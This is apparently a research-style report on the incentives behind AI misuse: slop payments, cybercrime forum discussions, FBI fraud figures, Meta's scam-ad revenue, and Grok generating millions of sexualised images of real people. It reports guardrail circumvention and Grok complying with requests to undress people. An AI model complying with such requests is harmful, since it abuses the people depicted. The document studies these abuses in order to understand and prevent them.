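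Chaimanowong proposes a bonus for every item that earns more than a certain amount, however its creator made it. In the example, only rare-breed pictures earn enough to qualify. A bonus of about 65% of the cost of a handmade picture would raise the share of rare breeds to 30% and lower the share of AI pictures to 78%. AI pictures would never disappear, because they cost nothing to make and some would earn the bonus too.

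The platform's revenue would rise by 6%, since more viewers would find something they liked. But the bonuses would cost about four times the extra revenue. Chaimanowong finds that a bonus can increase profit as well as revenue, but with these values the platform would make more profit without one.

The model assumes that people respond to money, so its results can't be evidence that they do. Two of its other assumptions leave out much of what spammers do. It assumes that each creator makes only one item, but some TikTok accounts post AI videos 70 times a day. It also assumes that AI users can't aim for whatever earns most, but people who used AI pictures to earn Facebook's bonuses learned from each other which subjects did well. If spammers can do the same here, they will make AI pictures of rare breeds and collect most of the bonuses.

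### Creators who lose income by mistake

Many YouTube creators make "faceless" videos, in which they never appear on camera. A typical one might have a narrator talking over photographs or old film. Constantin reports that some people who make such videos entirely by themselves say the campaign against slop is hurting them, because YouTube's recommendations now favour hosts who show their faces. YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale whether a video is AI slop. Viewers may well rate a human-made video as slop just because it looks poorly made.

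These complaints don't show how many creators have lost money because of YouTube's decisions. Some may have lost viewers to AI videos instead, which would be a reason for stricter rules. But YouTube does make mistakes. It apologised to a person with the paralysing disease ALS who speaks with an AI voice, and restored the payments it had stopped.

When slop channels are rare, even a fairly accurate check can stop payments to more legitimate channels than slop channels. Of the 15,000 popular channels in Kapwing's sample, 278 posted only slop. If a check caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would stop payments to 250 slop channels and 736 legitimate ones. Legitimate channels would then be about three-quarters of those that lost payments.

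Innocent creators could also suffer more than spammers. Someone who has spent years building one channel may lose their livelihood if it is penalized, while a spammer with 30 channels would lose only a thirtieth of the business. Appeals would help, but Gao and colleagues found no platform that offered them under its rules on earning money from AI content, and Medium states that its decisions are final. A platform could instead withhold the money while a person checks the channel, and pay it later if the channel is legitimate. This would only delay honest creators' income, while spammers would have to wait for money they might never receive.

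The risk of such mistakes depends on what the rule targets. Curl stopped paying everyone, so it didn't have to guess who had used AI. Honest researchers lost their bounties too, including those who still look for flaws by hand. Curl kept receiving good reports, but a platform that stopped paying all its creators might lose the ones who attract its audience.

### An experiment that could settle the question

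There is little causal evidence so far that payments drive AI abuse. Curl has the clearest record from before and after a change in payment rules. Invented reports fell, as the theory predicts, but AI tools improved at about the same time. Google's new rule coincided with other changes to search. YouTube and Tidal combined payment rules with closures or bans, and the public figures don't show how individual uploaders responded.

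Payments can increase uploads in general. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes an experiment where a content platform offered randomly chosen users different rewards for posting videos. The groups had behaved alike in the ten days beforehand, and users offered larger rewards were more likely to upload something. The experiment shows that a platform can run this kind of test, but the result may not carry over to people who run slop channels as a business, because the platform was trying to get ordinary users into the habit of posting.

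The missing study would do the same with slop. A platform could identify accounts that post mostly mass-produced AI content, have people check them to avoid punishing anyone by mistake, and stop paying a randomly chosen half for six months. It would have to tell the owners, and keep its moderation and recommendations the same for both groups, so that new AI models would affect both equally. Researchers would count each account's posts and look for the same videos on other platforms in case the owners had moved.

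That would show how existing accounts respond, but not whether payments attract new ones. To test that, the platform could end the payments in a randomly chosen set of countries first and in the others six months later, and compare how many new slop accounts appear in each group. It would have to assign creators to countries by where they are paid, since many make videos for audiences abroad.

If the unpaid accounts posted much less and didn't reappear elsewhere, payments would be driving much of the slop. If they moved to other platforms that pay, the motive would still be money, but one platform acting alone would achieve little. If most of them kept posting as before, either attention is enough of a reward or posting has become so easy that people hardly need a reason.

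## Fraud and cybercrime: what offenders, victims and advertisers reveal

Researchers rely on what criminals write to each other, what misuse AI companies detect, what victims report and what platforms earn from criminals' advertisements. They can't run an experiment that cuts off the income of randomly chosen fraudsters to see how they respond.

### What offenders write on forums

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and kept the threads that began after ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025, too many to read, so they chose some in three ways:

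- They drew 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates.
- They drew another 300 from across the topics that a computer program had sorted the threads into.
- They had a language model look for threads about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it. The model picked 2,603.

Two researchers read these threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. About 80% of the threads that the language model picked were relevant, and they were longer and more detailed than the rest. But nearly all of them were about coding, while the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common. Reading only the selected threads would have been misleading, because someone who searches for AI-assisted hacking will find some and may not notice how rare it is.

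Most of the practical discussion was about schemes that were around long before ChatGPT. People used AI to fill blogs with articles for advertising income, run social media bots, write e-books and chat with the targets of romance scams. Many of these schemes earned so little per attempt that people had to automate them to make a profit. Some of the AI versions still made only a few hundred dollars a week and took a lot of copying and editing by hand.

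This fits the prediction that AI misuse starts among people who already have a way to collect money. It isn't strong evidence against the capability view, since early chatbots were best at writing short, unremarkable texts. It is more informative that Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run botnets, manage servers or cash out. Criminals had already automated much of this work with older tools, so an agent that could do it might not have saved them much.

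AI also gave beginners little help. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly made for crime. The best known was WormGPT. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about how the chatbots might change hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners used them to learn or to build working tools. The apparent developers of one chatbot withdrew it and said it was just an unrestricted version of what anyone could already get.

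Experienced programmers saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary code and often in their day jobs. Beginners couldn't spot the AI's mistakes and could already download working scripts. AI therefore helped little, even where it could write the code.

### Guardrails and prices

Guardrails are the training, filters and account checks that block or hinder harmful requests to a model. After late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to slower, less capable models that they could run on their own computers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale abuse, even though a determined person can get past them.

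The complaints are good evidence that guardrails annoy criminals, but they don't show how much crime guardrails prevent, because a fraudster who wants a website or a polite email doesn't need to bypass them.

Prices could be a better measure. In 2023, one forum member offered to turn a woman's photograph into a fake nude for $1, or 90 photographs for $75. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what such services charge, since people pay for them only if they can't easily make the pictures themselves. Events in early 2026 offer a way to test this, because people used Grok, the image generator built into X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. If guardrails had been keeping prices up, they should have fallen when a mainstream product began making similar images.

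### Falling returns

Many forum members said they were earning less. From 2024, people with advertising-funded websites blamed chatbots and Google's AI summaries, which answer questions without sending readers to a website. They often responded by using AI to publish more.

This can be a sensible response. Suppose an article used to earn 10 cents and cost 8 cents to produce. If its income falls to 4 cents while AI cuts its cost to 1 cent, the profit rises from 2 cents to 3, so the site's owner has a reason to publish more. But other owners have the same reason, and as they all publish more, the income per article falls further.

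AI may have left romance scammers with fewer potential victims. Some scammers thought that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead, and that everyone else had become more suspicious of strangers online. One forum member advised another, who was working with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and charge more. Someone who forecast romance fraud only from the falling cost of writing messages would have missed this possible effect.

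The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. By then AI coding had become normal on the forums, especially with Anthropic's model Claude. People often announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Many reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce. In a typical thread about money, people mentioned low-paid manual work alongside their income from fraud. Scammers were also increasingly selling other forum members fake access to Claude.

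These posts are consistent with saturation. When almost anyone can produce a program, having one is worth little, and the seller still has to find customers. But unsuccessful people may post more than successful ones, and the researchers had no accounts or bank records to check what anyone earned.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime might eventually come through the job market, if programmers who lose their jobs turn to fraud. Incentive-based forecasts usually include what a crime pays, but they should also include what the offender could earn from legal work.

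### What the forums leave out

Anyone can join the forums that the Cambridge researchers studied, and one forum member pointed out that successful criminals have good reason to stay away or keep quiet. The researchers acknowledge that they can't see invite-only groups, large criminal organisations or people who only talk privately, and that some of the conversation may have moved to Telegram and Discord.

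They argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums. This is a good argument about software, because someone who writes a useful criminal program can rent it out. It is weaker for a fraud gang with its own staff, which gains nothing by teaching its competitors. Forum members who discussed the use of faked video to defraud companies were mostly repeating news stories, so the forums provide little evidence either way about that kind of fraud.

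AI companies can catch some of the people who don't post, because they can see what their users ask for. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and government, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms, some of more than $500,000. The same report described someone who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have made the ransomware work without AI, so the case is a counterexample to the finding that AI does little for unskilled people.

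Both criminals wanted money, but ransom demands and asking prices aren't income. Someone who demands $500,000 and gets nothing has lost time and taken a risk. To use these cases, a forecaster would need to know how many victims paid and how many copies of the ransomware sold.

OpenAI's June 2025 threat report described a more ordinary fraud, probably run from Cambodia. The scammers offered people high pay for trivial tasks, such as liking social media posts, and later asked them for money. They used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in languages including Spanish, Swahili and German. AI let an existing business reach people it might not otherwise have been able to talk to, much as it did for the low-return schemes on the forums.

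Company reports may make such cases seem more common than they are. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend, and that security and AI companies generally don't publish the underlying data. AI companies have more mixed motives, because a dramatic case embarrasses them but also makes their models look powerful and their investigators effective. When Anthropic reported a state-linked spying campaign in November 2025, some outsiders doubted the campaign's importance, pointing to how often the AI had failed.

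Even an honest company would tend to publish its most striking cases. A report on 17 victims can show that an attack is possible, but not whether one account in a thousand or one in ten million is being used for something similar. A company could estimate how common fraud is by investigating a random sample of accounts, and publish the result. The estimate would still miss criminals who use another company's model or run their own.

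### Organised scam operations

Large organisations run some of the most profitable fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force human trafficking victims to carry them out. A scammer typically makes contact through a text message, a dating app or an advertisement, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake trading platform. The platform shows invented profits to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears.

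Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025, in 61,559 complaints. The average loss was about $117,000 per complaint, enough to pay for weeks of conversation with one person and many failed attempts with others. Florêncio and Herley's dog's-name attack was unprofitable because it took too much work per victim, but a scam that takes someone's life savings can be profitable even if it takes a lot of work.

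The FBI reports that investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of different conversations quickly, and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives seem to endorse an investment. AI could reduce the cost of each conversation and persuade more people to pay. But scammers may save less on labour than an honest company would, because they don't pay normal wages. They might gain more from AI that helps workers write convincingly in languages the workers barely speak.

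Complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams rose 48% from 2024 to 2025, while losses rose 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. Scammers may have been using cheaper conversations to pursue people with less money. It could also be that more people with small losses had begun to report them, or that the FBI was reaching victims sooner. The FBI says its programme for warning people caught up in these scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

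Police raids could help show how these organisations use AI. If it replaces workers, investigators should find fewer people for each dollar stolen. If it only improves the workers' messages, the groups should still need about as many workers for each conversation, and may recruit more because each worker brings in more money.

### How much of the loss involves AI

In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre began publishing figures for complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall.

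| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
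| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% | 2.2% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send money. The table leaves out some smaller categories. About 40% of the AI-related complaints, accounting for 11% of the losses, don't appear under any listed type of crime.

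Investment fraud causes the largest losses overall and accounts for at least 71% of the losses involving AI, which fits the view that misuse follows profit. Victims reported losing much less, just over $5 million, to "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims of these scams can usually send only the money they have at hand, while an investment scammer can return to the same victim for months. Someone who had tested voice cloning might still have expected distress scams to be a major problem, because they are easy to imagine and hard to detect.

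Business email compromise fits less well. It is the second most costly crime in the table, yet only 1% of its losses involve AI. Perhaps ordinary emails already worked well enough. Or perhaps criminals do use AI and nobody notices, because a written request for a bank transfer looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The second explanation is a problem for all these figures. Victims can report AI only if they notice it or hear about it, and a fake video of a celebrity is easier to recognise afterwards than a well-written message. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may have been involved. AI could therefore be much more common than the table suggests, especially in crimes carried out mainly through text.

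The $893 million could also overstate the losses caused by AI. The FBI counts complaints "reporting AI-related information", which might include a fraud that offered shares in an imaginary AI company but didn't use AI. Even when scammers did use AI, the same people might have paid after talking to a human. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much AI has added to fraud.

Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. If all the recorded AI-related losses were new, they would account for about a fifth of the increase. The FBI has no comparable AI figure for 2024, so it can't yet show a trend. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so the victims look similar in age to those of online crime overall.

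The zero for ransomware deserves particular caution, because the FBI received 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI and warns that its figures for ransomware losses are artificially low. The figures usually exclude lost business, and some organisations don't report any amount. The FBI might also count threats to publish stolen data, like those in Anthropic's case with 17 victims, as extortion or data breaches rather than ransomware.

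Extortion ranks second among the AI-related crimes by number of complaints rather than dollars lost, with 1,764 complaints and an average loss of under $1,700. Much extortion involves sexual images, and young victims often have little money. In 2025, people under 20 made 11,316 reports of sexual extortion, with or without AI, and lost an average of $115. A criminal who can threaten thousands of people cheaply may still profit, but the money lost is a very poor measure of the harm.

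Investigators could estimate how much fraud uses AI by examining the criminals' devices and accounts in a random sample of closed cases, instead of asking the victims. Repeating this every year with the same definition of AI use would also show whether AI is spreading from investment fraud to crimes with smaller rewards.

### What Meta earned from scam advertisements

Fraudsters who buy advertisements leave another kind of evidence, which is the platform's record of what they paid. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents he had obtained, in the first of several articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

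In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This included illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as fraud. Scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed people 15 billion of them a day.

Together, these figures give a rough price for reaching a potential victim:

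$7 billion ÷ (15 billion × 365) = about $0.00128 per showing, or $1.28 per 1,000

At that price, a scammer who eventually collects $1,000 from each victim needs one victim per 780,000 showings to cover the cost of advertising. The scammer also has to pay for everything that happens after the click, but advertising is evidently cheap enough to sustain a fraud that almost everyone ignores, as email was for the pill sellers.

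Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents presented "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate advertisements, but he didn't provide a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. A fall in reports could mean fewer scams, better-disguised ones or users who had given up reporting. According to a 2023 document, Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports that other users had sent scam messages.

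According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices. Stone said that in tests this reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. The higher prices raise the cost per person reached in the profit formula, so they should drive out the scams that earn least from each viewer. The remaining scams would be those that take the most money, such as investment fraud, or those that AI has made more persuasive.

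According to another document, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. Meta also expected to pay up to $1 billion in fines, while the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk were bringing in $3.5 billion every six months. On those figures, Meta would make more money by paying the fines than by giving up the advertisements, though they leave out what it loses when users and honest advertisers stop trusting it. Stone gave that loss as a reason for fighting scams.

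Meta may now face larger fines. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to deal properly with scam ads. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue, which exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The maximum fine would exceed $12 billion, well above the estimated annual income from high-risk scam ads. Meta rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million ads in the previous year.

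American users and states have also sued Meta over scam advertisements. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that three people sued in September, saying they lost money to cryptocurrency schemes advertised on Facebook and Instagram. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state sued in October, alleging that Meta profits from scam advertisements and helps create them. The courts could reject these allegations.

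### Does a platform's income predict where AI fraud appears?

Meta's revenue figures cover all scam advertisements, including those made without AI. Some scammers do use AI. Smalley (2026) explains in *European Commission* that the Commission's finding covers advertisements in which AI-generated public figures claim to have made money from bogus investments. The advertisements led to fake websites, where scammers pressed people for their payment details.

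The platform's own AI can also help scam advertisers. Horwitz placed test advertisements on Facebook and Instagram asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's software offered ten alternative versions, some with AI-generated people and one promising "a steady weekly income with our proven system". It would have tested them all and spent more on whichever worked best. Horwitz declined, but the original advertisements reached more than 20,000 users and drew over three dozen inquiries. He replied that he was a reporter. Meta presumably built this tool for ordinary shops, and advertisers can use it without getting around any guardrails.

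Predicting fraud from a platform's current fraud income would be circular, because that income is high where fraudsters already are. A platform's general reliance on advertising isn't a good guide either. Google also relies on advertising, yet Meta concluded from an April 2025 review of fraudsters' online discussions that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Google had been checking advertisers' identities since 2020. According to the documents, Meta decided against checking all of its advertisers, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue.

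Changes in how strictly Meta enforced its rules provide better evidence. Reuters reported that 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content in 2024. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

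AI tools probably improved throughout this period, so their improvement can't easily explain why the share fell by half and then rose again. The enforcement team is a much better explanation. But the figures don't show what happened to AI-made advertisements, and the share can also change when honest companies spend more or less.

When Taiwan and Singapore required Meta to verify advertisers, the company found in tests that scam advertisements there fell by as much as 29%. But if Meta couldn't show an advertisement in Taiwan, its system showed it more often in other countries, without the scammers having to do anything. Meta acknowledged in an internal document that this moved the harm as well as the revenue.

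A platform's incentives therefore help predict which countries' users will see the most scams, because a company has less reason to act where nobody forces it to. If the European Commission forces Meta to verify its advertisers, AI-made investment scams should become rarer in the EU and more common in countries without such a rule. Checking this prediction against Meta's public library of advertisements could be misleading. According to Reuters, when Japanese regulators were using the library to look for scams, Meta's staff found out which searches they made and removed the scams that came up. Stone said this was not misleading, since the advertisements also disappeared from Meta's platforms. Researchers could instead ask a random group of people in each country to record the advertisements they see.

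## Misuse records and the cases money does not explain

Complaints to the FBI mostly record crimes that cost somebody money, so they contain little about misuse with other motives. Press reports cover a wider range. In 2024, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google used them to count generative AI misuse by motive. They collected 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by searching manually and with software that monitors social media, blogs and news sites. For each case they noted the tactics, such as impersonating someone or mass-producing posts, and made an educated guess at the goal.

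| Goal | Tactics recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from products or content | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Reaching a larger audience | 9 | 3.6% |
| Other or unclear | 25 | 10.0% |

These figures count tactics, so a case that combined three tactics counts three times. Without the research demonstrations, 96 of the remaining 212 entries (45%) involved making money, honestly or dishonestly. Another 31% were attempts to influence opinion.

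Some cases involved two motives. Consultants hired by a Philadelphia sheriff's team used AI to invent favourable news stories for the campaign website. The consultants were presumably working for money, while the campaign wanted votes.

Impersonation was the most common tactic, with 22 entries for fraud and 20 for influencing opinion. A test of voice cloning could have shown that both uses were possible, but not which would be more common.

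Of the 30 entries for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules, 28 were research. The other two were a tool that lets artists spoil AI training data and a chatbot without content restrictions. This fits the incentive view, since tricking a chatbot earns nothing by itself. But the records may miss profitable attacks, because a criminal who had found one would have kept it secret.

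### What the records miss

Journalists are more likely to write about a fake video of a president than about another romance scam. To illustrate with invented numbers, if they covered half of 100 political fakes and one in 1,000 of 20,000 romance scams, a researcher using news reports would find 50 political fakes and 20 scams, although the scams were 200 times as common. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that fakes of real people may attract more press attention.

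Reporters and fraud victims often can't tell that someone used AI, and propagandists and spies try to stay hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a shortage of systematic data, so more recent counts have the same weakness.

Incident databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single record in its incident monitor, but it covers around 3 million images that a chatbot made in less than two weeks. Marchal and colleagues' collection also counts as one case a fake video call that tricked a finance worker into sending $25 million. Counting records gives these two cases equal weight, but counting each image as an incident would make nearly all AI misuse appear to be sexual.

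The databases are therefore useful for noticing new kinds of misuse, but they can't show which kind is most common. Measuring that requires a sample of everything people do with a particular tool. Researchers were able to take such samples from Grok because it posted its pictures publicly.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. It has an account on X, where people can ask it questions in public posts. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, write that to make and spread a fake sexual image of a real person, an abuser used to have to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it. After xAI added image editing to X in December 2025, a user could do all of this by replying to someone's photograph with a short request.

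Grok had been able to make such pictures for months. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite a person who worked with Grok's image generator and had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025. This person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

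Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The nonprofit AI Forensics looked at more than 20,000 of them in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000. Fontana and colleagues looked at a later period, after X had introduced restrictions.

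| Analysis | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Images of people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
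| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Image conversations in which someone explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got it | 3% |

Conger and colleagues' share is 1.8 million images. The Center's share is about 3 million, out of a total that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as 4.6 million. The Center's definition could include an ordinary beach picture or a picture that someone requested of themselves.

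The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" made by Grok, but the Center's definition of a sexualised image didn't require nudity.

### What the restrictions changed

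On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, which greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. A week later, X said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not initially cover Grok's separate app and website.

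Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person, so they excluded many pictures that the Center would have included. Their 3% therefore doesn't show that the restrictions cut the share of sexual images from 65%, and they caution that they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. But they do show that the abuse continued, with 1,526 confirmed cases among about 50,000 conversations, spread over the whole five weeks.

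Those cases came from 839 people, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. Of these, 170 people made 56% of the requests, and the nine most active made 20%, or about 34 each. The requests may be even more concentrated than this, because the researchers saw only some of X's conversations, and a person who appears once in the sample may have made other requests.

About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Content creators, celebrities and private individuals each made up roughly a quarter, but these three shares are unreliable because the AI model that sorted targets by public role was right only 52% of the time. Donald Trump was a target in 20 conversations, where the motive may have been ridicule rather than sexual interest.

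Later checks also found gaps in the restrictions. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes tests in which Grok made sexualised images of people even after Reuters told it they had not consented. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January and had not reached a decision by mid-October.

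### Did people do it for attention?

Payments to users can't explain the surge. Users didn't need to sell the pictures, and X apparently did not introduce a new payment for them. Anyone hoping for a share of X's revenue from the views would normally have collected views only on the post requesting a picture, because Grok's account posted the pictures.

Attention is a more plausible incentive. The pictures were public, and a June 2025 post about Grok undressing women had already received more than 27 million views. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that the previous four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. In a sample of roughly 500 posts reported by the Guardian, nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Users coached one another on what to request, so some may have enjoyed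 taking part in a group activity.

Some users made their requests in replies to photographs that women had posted of themselves, where the women and their followers were likely to see the results. This suggests that humiliating the women was part of the appeal for at least some users, and a private tool would not have served that purpose as well.

Other evidence points to sexual interest as a motive even without an audience. According to Herald Business, The Information reported that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult material, citing two former xAI employees. People who use a chatbot privately for pornography get no likes for it, though much of this material may have been fictional or consensual.

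Researchers could separate these motives by comparing the same users' public and private requests. If users mainly wanted attention, they should make more requests in public, choose targets with large audiences, and lose interest when their posts get few views. If they mainly wanted the pictures, they should make about as many requests when other users can't see the replies. X could run this test on past requests, without letting anyone make new pictures.

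The number of images fell when X began charging for access, which suggests that many participants didn't want them enough to pay for a subscription. Public anger and fading novelty may also have contributed. The people in Fontana and colleagues' later sample were presumably all subscribers, although they may have been paying X for other features.

### Ease, publicity and the company's interests

The episode is strong evidence for the capability view, since an abuse that earned people little or no money became common soon after it became easy. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams had essentially forecast this, repeatedly warning managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

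But a test of Grok's abilities in mid-2025 would not have predicted the timing. Grok could already undress people in images then, and the largest increase came after xAI put image editing into X and Musk drew attention to it. More people would probably have discovered the feature without his posts, so it is hard to say how much of the increase he caused.

The company had its own reasons to make Grok popular. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot, while xAI relaxed its restrictions on sexual material. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. The publicity probably contributed, though we can't separate its effect from that of other changes to Grok using these figures.

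French prosecutors told US authorities they suspected that the deepfakes controversy "may have been deliberately generated" to raise the value of Musk's companies, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. The episode also created costs. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which had bought xAI, estimated the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million.

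Commercial pressure could explain why xAI offered the tool with few guardrails, but it doesn't explain why users wanted to undress strangers, so a forecaster needed to consider users' motives too. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that European law required X to publish annual assessments of its risks, yet none of its three reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a low risk.

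### The market for sexual images made without consent

People were already paying for such pictures before Grok made them for free. Some use an "undressing" or "nudify" service, and others commission a picture or video from someone who can make one. Fontana and colleagues cite studies of 20 popular nudify websites and 29 undressing apps, which found that the owners mainly marketed them for use on women and charged in several ways. Marchal and colleagues counted 22 entries for sexual images of adults, of which half involved making money and eight involved harassment.

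That count probably missed most of the customers. A website that sells thousands of fake nudes may appear in the news, but a man who makes one of a colleague and shows it to nobody won't. Press reports are therefore better evidence of the sellers' motives than of the customers'.

Advertising connects people who misuse AI for money with people who misuse it for other reasons. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers if they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. The person who writes such a post may care only about the fee, but the reader who pays it wants something else, such as sexual gratification, revenge or power over the neighbour.

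Some sellers offer tools for making pictures. People can adapt a free image generator to a particular subject by training it on a small set of examples, then share the resulting model. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing websites for models whose descriptions advertised uses that the major sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 by the end of May 2026, counting different versions and copies separately. The most popular had more than 19 million downloads.

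About 76% of the models were for sexual or nude content and 38% for copying protected characters or other intellectual property, with many in both groups. Only 935, or 4%, were for imitating real people. The study is therefore mostly about pornography and copyright, and its totals greatly overstate the market for sexual images of real people. The real-person models can still do serious harm. In 16 cases, the developer had trained a model on one content creator's social media pictures.

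Very few models advertised other abuses. Wang and colleagues found 58 for spam and deception, 20 for political misinformation and one for hate or extremism. This doesn't mean people rarely use AI for these purposes, because a propagandist can usually get a suitable picture from an ordinary image generator. People have more reason to build a special model when ordinary ones refuse a request or handle it badly.

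Some developers made money from their models. One published a basic version for free and sold the full version to subscribers. Another offered to train models to order and sent customers to an online shop with more than 3,000 recorded payments. The largest commercial operation covered 668 models. Its online form listed prices for 649 characters and art styles, and it displayed 914 completed commissions. Most of its business involved pornography and fictional characters.

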